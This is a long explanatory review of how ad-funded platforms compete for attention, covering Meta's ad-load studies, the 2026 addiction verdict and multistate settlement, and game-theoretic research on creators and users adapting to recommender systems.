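Ads are easier to measure than addictiveness. Since 2013, Meta has shown no ads to a randomly chosen group of users, and Goodman and colleagues compared this group with users who see ads. At typical levels, ads reduce daily use by 2.0 minutes on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. The researchers estimate that 10% more ads would cut time by about 0.9% on Facebook and 0.4% on Instagram.

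These are tiny effects. Facebook could show 10% more ads per minute, lose less than 1% of people's time and still end up with about 9% more ad views, so it is odd that it doesn't. Goodman and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- When one person spends less time on Facebook, her friends have less reason to be there, so an increase for everyone would cost more time than the experiment shows.
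- More ads may push down the price that advertisers pay for each one, and users may pay less attention to them.
- More ads on Facebook may draw advertisers away from Instagram, which Meta also owns.

Boasberg also wrote in the ruling that Meta's policy was to raise ad load only when the quality of its ads was improving. He inferred that the real burden on users had not grown, partly because they increasingly bought what the ads offered. Those purchases show that the ads reached more buyers, but they are weaker evidence of how the ads affected everyone else. He also found that Meta shows more ads to people it predicts will react less to them. He considered this normal business practice, and it may well be, but it means that the people who find it hardest to leave an app see the most ads.

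Goodman and colleagues also estimate what would happen if Facebook and Instagram became separate companies. The split would have two opposing effects on how many ads Facebook shows. Some users who are annoyed by Facebook's ads now go to Instagram, so Meta keeps part of their time. A separate Facebook would lose that time and would have more reason to show fewer ads. But when Facebook sells fewer ads, some advertisers move to Instagram and push up ad prices there. A separate Facebook would no longer benefit from those higher prices, so it would sell more ads.

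The first effect is small because when people spend less time on Facebook or Instagram, little of that time goes to the other app. The size of the second depends on how readily advertisers switch between the two apps. The researchers could not measure this, so they calculated results for a wide range of assumptions. If advertisers never switch, users gain almost nothing from a split. If they switch in proportion to market shares, ad load rises by 3.7% on Facebook and 9.8% on Instagram, and users' benefit falls by about 1.0%. If the model instead uses the FTC's narrow market definition, a split always helps users.

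The authors' work for Meta is a reason to be careful with this result, as is the model's reliance on Meta's internal data for network effects, costs and users' tendency to ignore ads. The model also assumes that demand for time is linear, that the annoyance of ads is separate from the value of the app, and that a split would not change the companies' costs. The last assumption probably favours a split, since separation could make each company less efficient. The analysis centres on ad load, so it doesn't show whether two rival companies would build better feeds or more addictive ones, which could easily matter more to users than a 1% change.

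The researchers also estimate that users get a daily benefit worth about $3.40 from Facebook and $2.10 from Instagram, after subtracting $0.70 and $0.20 for the annoyance of ads. They infer the benefit from how people respond to payments for staying off the platforms. If some people use the platforms partly out of compulsion, this method counts the compulsion as a benefit.

Advertisers would view a split differently, since more ads usually mean cheaper ads. In Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti's model in *Attention Oligopoly*, platforms control access to people's attention, and a new shop or manufacturer can win customers only if it can advertise to them. When two platforms with the same users merge, the combined company may sell fewer ads at higher prices. Established sellers can then keep newcomers out, and people pay more for ordinary products.

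The harm from merging two apps depends on how much their audiences overlap. If a shopper uses both, a new firm that finds ads on one too expensive can reach her through the other, and a merger removes that option. Firms never had that option if the audiences are entirely different. A split that exposed Instagram's users to 10% more ads might therefore irritate them as viewers but save them money as shoppers.

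In the model in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, a competitor's switch to highly addictive content may also lead Instagram to show fewer ads, even though the competitor has become worse at attracting people. Instagram may give up so much profit by cutting ads that people use it more than before. Meta did put fewer ads on Reels when it was competing with TikTok, so rivalry may expose users to fewer ads but more addictive content.

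### The verdict against Meta and Google

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media companies of addicting young people by design. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM, or Kaley. According to the Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, she was 6 when she first used YouTube and 9 when she first used Instagram. She testified that her childhood use of these apps went on "all day long".

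American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that this was a "substantial factor" in harming her. It set damages at $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

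A substantial factor need not be the main cause. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had blamed social media. YouTube argued that it resembles television and that she averaged one minute a day on its Shorts. The jurors found the companies partly responsible in one case, but the verdict doesn't show how often these features harm people.

Design and content are also easier to separate in law than in practice. An endless feed of dull videos would not hold people's attention, and the recommender system is designed to choose videos that will.

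Research on the features themselves also distinguishes between holding attention and causing addiction. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, notes that researchers have found it easier to show the first. It cites a review in which Monge Roffarello and colleagues drew on 43 papers to identify eleven harmful design patterns for capturing attention. The list shows how platforms keep people scrolling, but diagnosing an addiction would require much more evidence.

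The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. No other California case of this kind has reached a verdict since. The plaintiff in a case due for trial in August settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and dropped the remaining claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that in the next case, with two teenage plaintiffs, all four companies settled on confidential terms, the last being Snap on 2 November. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* reports more than 3,300 such suits in California's state courts, as well as suits by over 1,000 school districts across the country. One small district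 in Kentucky was due to receive $27 million from settlements.

### A settlement that depends on rivals

We can learn more about competition from the largest agreement so far than from the verdict. In August 2026, just after a federal trial began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of states and territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas.

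Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined for users under 18, and to block most of both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Parents can relax these limits. If TikTok and YouTube adopt the same measures, Meta will cut the daily limit to one hour and extend the night-time block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Engadget's *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* quotes the company as saying, "we cannot do it alone". About $5.3 billion of the settlement also depends on what its rivals agree to.

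This is the kind of joint restraint that Ichihashi and Kim recommend to platforms when addictive features are costly to develop. Each platform would gain from a common cap, but none wants to be the only one to accept it, because a teenager who reaches Meta's limit can open TikTok. Meta's conditions are not proof that competition had forced it to make its apps addictive, since any company that has to accept an expensive restriction would like its rivals to bear it too.

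A two-hour limit also changes Meta's incentives only for teenagers who would otherwise stay longer, and time spent messaging doesn't count towards it. Below the limit, every extra minute is worth as much to Meta as before. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* points out that the agreement leaves personalised recommendations and targeted advertising in place, although teenagers can choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay.

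The European Union tackles the design more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' health. In 2024, TikTok promised the European Commission that it would withdraw a scheme in its TikTok Lite app that gave people points for watching videos, and the Commission made the promise legally binding. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system. It suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll and change how it recommends videos. TikTok rejected the finding. If the Commission confirms the finding in a final decision, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

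European regulators can therefore demand changes to the recommender system, which the American settlement mostly does not address. But if the Commission acts against one app at a time, the first app to comply may lose users to the others.

### Did competition cause it?

A platform that earns money from ads has an incentive to keep people longer whether or not it has rivals, so evidence that a feature is addictive doesn't show that competition produced it. In a 2020 paper that Ichihashi and Kim quote, Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli blamed a lack of competition, arguing that Facebook's market power allows "the serving of addictive and exploitative content to consumers". The table's 60-minute row supports their argument, while its 36-minute row supports the opposing view.

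The best evidence that a rival changed a platform's design comes from the internal documents in the FTC case. Meta estimated that TikTok accounted for almost a quarter of the time Instagram lost in 2019, before most Americans had tried the app. According to a document for Meta's board, TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue. According to another, young adults had cut their time on Meta's apps by 11% in eighteen months. Meta then rebuilt Facebook and Instagram around Reels. Competition from TikTok clearly led to that change, and Reels made people stay much longer. The test of Reels did not settle whether it also made them worse off.

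Kaley's case is weaker evidence about TikTok's influence. She was 20 at the time of the verdict, so she must have joined YouTube around 2012 and Instagram around 2015. TikTok did not arrive in the United States until 2018, so whatever hooked her as a child wasn't a response to it. Instagram had other rivals by 2015, including Snapchat, but it had belonged to Facebook since 2012, and even a company with no rivals would have earned more from a nine-year-old who kept scrolling.

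## How do creators compete for the attention that algorithms allocate?

Many creators post what they expect the feed to show, so when engineers change a ranking formula to hold viewers longer, they also change which videos people make. Each creator chooses a topic, how much work to put in, and whether to use tricks such as a misleading title. The recommender system then divides a limited number of views among them, so a creator who gains views often takes them from someone else.

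### Two creators and a hundred viewers

In a hypothetical example, two creators each make either comedy or news for an app with 100 viewers. Each viewer watches at most one clip, and only if it matches her taste. If both creators choose the same topic, they split its fans equally.

| | 60 comedy fans, 40 news fans | 70 comedy fans, 30 news fans |
|---|---|---|
| Both make comedy | 30 views each | 35 views each |
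| One makes comedy, the other news | 60 and 40 views | 70 and 30 views |
| Both make news | 20 views each | 15 views each |

With 60 comedy fans and 40 news fans, the news creator would fall from 40 views to 30 by switching to comedy, so she stays with news and every viewer gets a clip. With 70 comedy fans and 30 news fans, she gains 5 views by switching. Both creators then make comedy, so the other creator loses 35 views and the 30 news fans get nothing.

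Suppose a share *s* of viewers likes comedy, the rest like news, and each group has one creator. The news creator reaches 1 − *s* of viewers. If she switched to comedy, she would split that audience evenly with the other creator and reach *s*/2. She switches if *s*/2 > 1 − *s*, which means *s* > 2/3.

Economists measure this kind of loss with the price of anarchy, the best achievable total welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. If every viewer who gets a suitable clip adds 1 to total welfare, the price of anarchy with 70 comedy fans is 100/70, or about 1.43. It peaks at 1.5 at the tipping point, then falls towards 1 as the number of comedy fans grows, because fewer viewers are left without a suitable clip.

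*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) derives the general condition for creators' choices of topic to be stable when each user likes only one kind of content. If *m* users like a topic and *n* creators make it, each of those creators gets *m*/*n* views. The choices are stable if no creator could get more views by switching to another topic and sharing its users with the creators already there. For example, if 70 users like comedy and 30 like news, two creators would both make comedy, for 35 views each. With three creators, one would make news for 30 views, because a third comedy creator would get only about 23.

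Under the same condition, a taste that 1% of viewers share gets its own creator only if there are about a hundred creators. That creator would also have to cover her costs from that 1%, a requirement the example leaves out.

### Creators who never settle

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) prove that a recommender system that is fair to creators and always shows the viewer something can't guarantee a stable outcome in every market. They call a system fair if it decides for each viewer separately, never shows her an item that gives her no satisfaction, treats equally satisfying items alike, and shows her favourite item more often than any less satisfying one.

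Their proof uses a market like this one, with three viewers and invented satisfaction scores:

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| News | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sport | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

In a simple example, two creators compete for three viewers. Each creator picks a topic, and the app shows each viewer the clip that viewer prefers. News wins two of the three viewers against comedy, sport wins two against news, and comedy wins two against sport. As in rock-paper-scissors, each topic loses to another, so the losing creator can always switch to the topic that beats her rival's, and the switching never ends.

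Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz propose a system that draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each viewer, then picks at random among the clips whose satisfaction score for her is at least that number. If no clip qualifies, it shows nothing. They call this the Shapley mediator, after a rule for dividing a group's earnings by what each member contributes. With the scores above, two creators average 1.15 views each if they choose different topics, whichever those are, and 0.7 each if they choose the same one, so once their topics differ, neither gains by switching.

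This stability lowers viewers' total satisfaction, which is 1.77 under the Shapley mediator but would be 2.3 if the app always showed the better clip and the creators kept switching topics in response to each other. In other markets the Shapley mediator can be better for viewers, as it is in one of the paper's examples. But Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz show that there is no limit to how much viewers can lose from creators' strategic behaviour, either under their system or under one that always shows the best match. They can limit the loss to a factor of at most 4 only by assuming that viewers like an empty slot as much as the best possible item, which may be true of advertisements but is hardly true of a video feed.

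### Longer lists and the right payment

Constant switching doesn't necessarily hurt viewers, so Yao, Li and colleagues don't assume that creators settle into stable choices in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023). They measure average welfare while creators keep adjusting, and assume only that creators learn from experience well enough that, in hindsight, no single fixed choice would have served them much better. In their model, the platform shows each user the *K* most relevant items, and the user picks one, partly according to a mood that the platform can't predict. The platform pays creators in proportion to the satisfaction they provide.

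Under these assumptions, the price of anarchy is always below 2 in the long run, so users get more than half of the best achievable welfare. The guarantee is weakest when the platform shows only one item or when users' choices are entirely predictable. It improves slowly as the list grows: with little randomness in choices, the upper limit is 1.93 for two items and 1.84 for five, and the formula gives 1.61 for fifty. Simulated results were better than the limit. Across ten random markets with five creators, the highest price of anarchy was 1.72 when the platform showed one item and 1.42 when it showed five.

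The outcome of competition among creators depends on how the platform pays them. Suppose a creator can make either a bland clip that 60 viewers would watch and value at 0.05 each, or a specialist clip that 40 other viewers would value at 1 each. If she is paid per view, she makes the bland clip, and viewers get a total value of 3. If she is paid in proportion to viewers' satisfaction, she makes the specialist clip, and they get 40. The less viewers value the bland clip, the larger the ratio of the second total to the first. Yao and colleagues prove that this ratio, called the price of anarchy, can be arbitrarily large when creators are paid per view. They note that platforms use both methods, more often paying established creators for engagement (satisfaction) and new ones for exposure (views).

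Yao and colleagues' case for paying creators by engagement, though, depends on their assumption that engagement and satisfaction are the same.

### Mixing topics or specialising

The creators described so far had to pick one topic, but a clip can also mix topics, as news satire does. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) lets creators choose any mixture and any level of quality. Each viewer sees the clip that suits her best. Creators earn one unit per viewer. Better clips cost more to make, and how fast the cost rises with quality depends on an exponent β.

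If one viewer likes only comedy and another likes only news, a creator can serve both with one mixed clip or two separate ones. A clip with amounts *a* of comedy and *b* of news could cost (*a*² + *b*²) to the power β/2 to make. A mixed clip with one unit of each then costs 2 to the power β/2, while two separate clips with one unit each cost 2 in total. The mixed clip is cheaper when β is 1, at 1.41, but costs twice as much as the separate clips when β is 4. Creators specialise when β is above 2, and below that they can all settle on the same mixture.

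The more similar viewers' tastes are, the more steeply costs must rise before creators specialise. For two equally large groups of viewers, the threshold is 2/(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the groups' tastes, drawn as arrows. At 60 degrees the threshold is 4, and if the tastes are identical, creators never have to specialise.

Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the number of creators doesn't affect this threshold. In the comedy and news example, by contrast, a third creator was enough to restore the news, because nobody could make a clip that appealed to both audiences. Creators who specialise can also keep some profit, which competition removes when they all make the same mixture.

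The way a platform pays can push creators further towards a single topic. In Acharya and colleagues' model, when a clip matches a viewer's tastes more closely, the app shows it to the viewer more often and the viewer engages with it more. Each creator therefore puts all her effort into one feature. These features are patterns that an algorithm finds in users' behaviour, so they may not correspond to recognisable genres.

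### Clickbait and quality

Creators can raise engagement through tricks, such as sensational titles, as well as through quality. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who choose how much of each to use. Viewers like quality and dislike tricks, but quality takes more effort to produce. A viewer skips a clip if watching it would leave her worse off than not watching.

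In a simple version of the model, a clip's engagement is its quality plus its tricks, and the viewer's benefit is 1 + quality − tricks. Tricks are free, while quality costs the creator as much as it adds to the viewer's benefit. Two creators compete to be shown, and the winner gains 1.

Each creator adds clickbait until the viewer's net benefit falls to zero, since any more would make her skip the clip. A clip of quality 0.5 can have a clickbait level of 1.5, while one of quality 0 can have a level of only 1. High-quality clips therefore contain more clickbait than poor ones, because the viewer tolerates more of it in a better clip. The clip she sees has an average quality of 0.67, but her net benefit from watching it is zero.

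If the app instead picked clips at random, neither creator would put effort into quality or tricks, and the viewer's benefit would be 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement is worse for viewers than random selection whenever viewers are all alike and would benefit from a clip made without any effort. The last condition may not hold in practice, since a random selection from everything people upload could be unwatchable. When viewers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, either method can be better for them.

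Surprisingly, the paper finds that quality can fall when tricks take more effort. Creators still need tricks to win, so they put more of their effort into them and less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that publishing a ranking formula, as Twitter did, may raise quality by making the formula easier to game. But this might not help viewers, because in the simple version of the model, where tricks take no effort, viewers get no benefit from the good clips they watch.

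Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. If viewers vary widely in their tolerance for tricks, each creator aims at one kind of viewer and can win only a small audience, so they invest little in quality. In such markets, a platform would get more engagement by ranking on quality, but it would first have to measure quality, perhaps by asking some users what they thought of the clips they watched.

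Immorlica and colleagues test the link between clickbait and quality on a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated tweets from their personalised and chronological feeds. The researchers use the author's anger, as readers judged it, to stand for tricks, and the number of likes to stand for quality. The rank correlations, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, are weak:

| | Personalised feed | Chronological feed |
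|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Political tweets | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Other tweets | 0.05 | 0.00 |

These figures are consistent with the theory but are only a weak test of it. Likes are a form of engagement, which tricks are supposed to raise, so the same pattern would appear if anger attracted likes and had nothing to do with quality. In the personalised feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets than for either group alone, which suggests that part of the overall correlation comes from political tweets being both angrier and more popular.

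### How a platform could reward creators

A platform can sometimes avoid leaving many viewers unserved by paying a creator a small bonus. In the market with 70 comedy fans, a bonus worth slightly more than 5 views would persuade one creator to switch to news, and the app would serve 30 more viewers. But to set the bonus, the platform has to know about these viewers, who leave few traces in its logs if it has nothing to show them.

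The platform can also change how it divides views among competing clips. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, study a contest in which the platform ranks clips by quality and gives each rank a fixed share of recommendations. The best division depends on whether the platform cares about the clips people see or about everything that creators post. For three creators whose costs rise with the square of quality, the paper's formulas give these averages:

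| Division of recommendations | Quality of what creators post | Quality of what viewers see |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the best clip | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Half each to the best two, nothing to the worst | 0.56 | 0.62 |

In this model, viewers are always best served when the top clip gets all the attention. If the platform instead wants to raise the average quality of all posts, and better clips take steeply more effort to make, it should divide attention equally among all creators except the one in last place, who gets none. If only the top clip were rewarded, many creators would decide that first place is out of reach and make little effort. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that a platform with both goals should give the top clip the most attention, the last clip none, and all the others equal shares.

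The model assumes that viewers agree on quality and that the platform can measure it. If a platform ranks by engagement instead, a winner-take-all contest also gives creators the strongest incentive to use clickbait.

Creators respond to how a platform learns about its users, too. Platforms estimate tastes from sparse, noisy data, and usually apply regularisation, which limits how much a few clicks can change an estimate. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025), strong regularisation shrinks users' estimated interest in rare kinds of content the most. This is a sensible precaution if the available content is fixed, but if creators respond, they start making content to suit the distorted estimates.

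Wang and colleagues find that a platform should regularise less when creators adapt, provided that its users mainly like popular content. For users with niche tastes, regularisation should be weak whether or not creators adapt. Experiments with film ratings and Amazon product reviews gave the same result. The creators in these experiments were simulated, and in the model they can change their content freely. Real creators who had spent years building an audience would probably adapt less, so the best level of regularisation would be closer to the one for fixed content.

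### How unequal attention is

On Twitter in 2016, 20% of users had more than 96% of all followers and received 93% of retweets, according to measurements by Linhong Zhu and Kristina Lerman. The Gini coefficient for followers was 0.94. It would be 0 if everyone had the same number of followers and close to 1 if one person had them all.

Such figures can arise without large differences in talent. In the contest where the best clip gets everything, one creator gets all the views even though all are equally able. Popularity also attracts more popularity. In a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, success in an artificial music market became both more unequal and harder to predict when listeners could see what others had downloaded. Recommender systems can have a similar effect. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz cite a study of Behance, a site for creative work, which found that standard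 recommendation methods tended to make already popular creators more popular.

Some evidence also suggests that creators adapt to algorithms. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite reports that musicians changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payments, and that personalised recommendations led to low-budget films for specific audiences. These reports support the models' basic assumption, but they don't separate the effect of ranking from that of payment, and they provide little evidence on whether listeners and viewers benefited. A better test would track the same creators before and after a ranking change and compare their work with that of similar creators the change didn't affect.

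### Posting on several apps

According to the court in the Meta case, creators often post the same clip to TikTok, Reels and Shorts. They then choose topics for the combined audience, which can help or hurt the viewers of any one app.

In the example with 70 comedy fans and 30 news fans, both creators made comedy. If they also post their clips to a second app with 40 comedy fans and 60 news fans, the combined audience is 55% comedy fans, and one of them makes news. The first app's 30 news fans then get a news clip. Adding a second app can also remove news. If an app with 60 comedy fans and 40 news fans were the only app, one creator would make news. If the two creators also post to an app with 80 comedy fans and 20 news fans, the combined share of comedy fans rises to 70%, both make comedy, and the first app's news fans no longer get a news clip.

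Either of two apps could pay a bonus to bring back a news creator, but her clip would appear on both, so each would rather let the other pay. A platform that wants to discourage clickbait faces the same problem. If it accounts for only a third of a creator's views, she may keep a sensational title that works on the other two platforms where she posts.

### Competing with AI-generated content

Generative AI makes clips cheaper to produce, which can help viewers whom human creators neglect. For example, if two creators both make comedy for an audience of 70 comedy fans and 30 news fans, anyone who can generate news clips for almost nothing can serve the news fans without taking views from the comedians.

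When humans and machines compete for the same viewers, the technology's effect depends on who can use it. In the simplest case of the model by Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, two creators compete for one viewer. Whoever makes the better clip wins the viewer, who is worth 1 to them, and quality costs as much to produce as it is worth to the viewer. Each creator then chooses a quality at random between 0 and 1, and the clip the viewer sees has an average quality of 0.67.

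If one creator now uses AI and pays only a tenth as much for the same quality, the other makes no effort 90% of the time in equilibrium, because she can no longer expect to recover her costs. The AI user wins 95% of the time without making better clips than before, and the quality the viewer sees falls to 0.52. If both creators had the same AI tools, competition would push them to spend the savings on quality, which would rise to 6.7, ten times its level before AI.

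Adding many new creators can also lower quality, even if they have no cost advantage, because each creator has less chance of winning and puts in less work. With ten equal creators instead of two, the average quality of all posts falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the average quality of the post the viewer sees falls from 0.67 to 0.53. In the models, a human's clip and a machine's clip of equal quality are interchangeable. But someone who watches a comedian because she likes him may not accept a substitute, so creators with loyal audiences are probably safer than those whose viewers come only from recommendations.

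AI also makes tricks for getting attention easier. An operator can generate a hundred titles for one clip and keep whichever gets the most clicks. A platform that ranks by engagement would then promote the winning title. Developers can also train language models directly on what audiences choose.

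## How do audiences influence the algorithms and one another?

Audience members adapt to recommender systems too. A viewer may skip a cat video she would enjoy because she doesn't want twenty more, or like a friend's dull post so that the app keeps showing her that friend's posts. If she is thinking about her future feed, her clicks depend on how she believes the algorithm works, and she might click differently under another algorithm. Engineers, however, usually treat a click as evidence about the video or post alone.

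### A horror fan who ignores comedies

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model the interaction between one user and one platform as a game. The platform first commits to an algorithm and a set of user types. The user, who knows both, then decides how to behave. A naive user clicks on whatever she likes at that moment, while a strategic user clicks in the pattern that will get her the best recommendations in the long run.

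Their example is a film app that sorts users into three types: people who click only on horror, people who click only on comedy, and people who click on anything. Suppose the app has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies (the numbers are invented). If she clicks on everything she likes, her clicks on the two comedies rule out the horror type. The app then classifies her as someone who clicks on anything and recommends all twenty films equally often. She likes 50 of every 100 recommendations. If she ignores the comedies, the app classifies her as a horror fan and recommends only horror, and she likes 80 of every 100.

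By behaving strategically, the user corrects for categories that don't fit her. The platform also gains, because it earns money from clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting the user's strategic behaviour never hurts the platform, as long as the platform doesn't change its algorithm or its list of types.

Predictions from her log can fail once the platform changes something. The log contains no sign that she likes any comedy, so if the managers consider demoting violent films, including most of her favourites, they will predict that she would click less. In fact she might start clicking only on comedies and get a good feed that way. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform using such data can predict a loss of clicks from a change that would bring a gain. The prediction can be badly wrong even if the change is tiny and the platform's set of types is detailed enough to describe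 almost any behaviour.

Adding a more accurate type can also make recommendations worse. Suppose the engineers assume that people of the three original types click on half the films in a category they like. They then add a fourth type, "mostly horror", for people who click on 80% of horror films and 10% of comedies. This type describes our user better than the others do. But the app recommends films in proportion to the predicted chance of a click, so she gets one comedy for every eight horror films and likes only 73 of every 100 recommendations.

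Ignoring the comedies no longer helps her. Someone who clicks on 80% of horror films and no comedies looks more like the new type than like a horror fan who clicks on half. To pass as a horror fan again, she would have to skip so many good horror films that she would click on at most about 66 of every 100. She is better off accepting the new feed, and the platform gets 73 clicks, down from 80.

In this version, the app could avoid the loss by showing her only the films with the highest predicted chance of a click. Cen and colleagues also prove that the problem isn't confined to this way of recommending. They assume that the user understands the algorithm perfectly, which nobody outside the company does.

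A platform might respond by tracking behaviour that people don't think to control, such as how fast they scroll, but users who learn about this can change how they scroll too. Cen and colleagues would rather remove the reason for strategic behaviour, for example by letting users choose their algorithm or give feedback directly.

### Do people really do this?

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed data from 657, excluding participants with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked the songs at random whatever the participant did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in recommendations.

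The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical taste of the general population. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing new.

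Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard about listening time. The group without information fell in between. A hint from the researchers could explain the higher figure, but it less easily explains the lower one, because the message about listening time didn't mention likes.

Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm more. Age made less difference than the researchers expected. People over 35 adapted too, though they made fewer fast skips than younger participants.

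If people adapt in order to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should matter most to those who expect to receive recommendations. The researchers were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. Perhaps participants applied habits from Spotify even when they expected no recommendations. That would still be adaptation to an algorithm, but more automatic than the model describes.

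In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing such things on real platforms. One wanted to hear more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others browsed in private mode or kept several YouTube accounts. The 47% is a rough estimate, because the question suggested examples and ChatGPT sorted the answers. Its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten sessions.

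The experiment shows that people try to steer an algorithm, but not whether they succeed, because the player ignored everything they did. It also gives platforms a reason to be careful with their own tests, since a new algorithm might get more likes because people are trying to correct it.

### Steering against one's own impulses

The horror fan knows what she wants and acts on it, but Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between impulse and reflection suggested that many people don't manage to. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks whether such people can still get a feed that serves them. In his model, a user decides on reflection whether to start an item, but how long she stays depends on impulse. The algorithm's objective is to maximize the time she spends.

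Shirali also reverses the order of moves, so users commit to their habits first and the algorithm then responds as well as it can. This order seems reasonable for a feed that retrains every night on millions of people's behaviour, although a person who struggles with her impulses may find it hard to commit to a habit.

In one of his examples, a listener wants calm music while she works but also loves a distracting singer. Suppose she listens to 30 songs whenever she starts with the singer, and to only 10 when she starts with calm music. If she accepts both every time, the app will always offer the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the app, she has to accept the singer less than a third of the time, because at one third, the singer would also average 10 songs per offer.

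She gets nothing from the app on days when she refuses the singer. Suppose a day with the singer is worth 1 to her, a day with calm music is worth 3, and the app switches after five refusals. Over eight days, she would get 8 by always accepting the singer and 9 by refusing him for five days and then enjoying three days of calm music. Over seven days, she would get 7 by accepting and only 6 by refusing. She should therefore try to change the app only if she looks at least eight days ahead.

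Shirali calls this minimum the critical horizon. The model discounts future rewards rather than using a fixed number of days, but the logic is the same. People who don't look far enough ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal, even though they moved first.

The critical horizon can be long, but Shirali shows that a slightly burdensome signal can shorten it a lot. The signal could be a button that only records the user's disapproval. In the example, suppose that pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5 and that the app then needs only one refusal. Looking two days ahead is now enough, because she gets 2.5 by refusing once and 2 by accepting the singer twice.

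The same conflict can arise with a chatbot that charges for each exchange. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer just wants a quick answer. These results are theoretical, and Shirali assumes the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. A real "not interested" button helps only if the company's system gives it enough weight.

### One person's clicks in another person's feed

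The number of refusals the listener needs depends on what other users choose. If most people who open the app at that hour want the singer, one refusal is weak evidence that the listener is different. Her clicks also affect other people. On a real platform, the participant who liked a bad punk song to get better ones would make that song slightly more likely to reach other punk fans. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Haupt and colleagues in which strategic users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, which affects minorities in particular.

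Careful feedback also benefits people who didn't give it, so each user would rather leave the effort to others, as with the experimental recommendations in the pooled-data market.

A group can deliberately influence a recommender. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) study fans who want a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist's new song. Each fan adds the song to one playlist and changes nothing else. The service trains its model on all playlists to learn which songs tend to follow which.

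Adding the song at the same position in every playlist achieves very little. A song gets recommended only if it is among the model's top choices for a given playlist, so support spread thinly over many contexts is wasted. The fans can do better in two ways:

- They find the most common song in their playlists and put the new song directly before it. They repeat this with the remaining playlists until they have used them all. This concentrates their support on similar contexts.
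- They put the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half the songs in the data appear only once, so a single playlist may be enough to determine what the model recommends after one of them.

The first method needs only the fans' own playlists. The second also needs an estimate of how popular each song is on the whole service, which the fans could get from public playlists or streaming counts.

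Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested both methods on a model that the French streaming service Deezer had used for its customers. They trained the model on Spotify playlists. With as few as 60 playlists, less than 0.01% of the data, the new song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the training playlists. If 0.01% of training playlists contained the song, for instance, the model could recommend it for 0.25% of other playlists. The model recommended the song up to 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often in the data.

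The campaign did little harm to other listeners. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a relevant song. The lost recommendations were spread across artists of varying popularity rather than taken from a single competitor.

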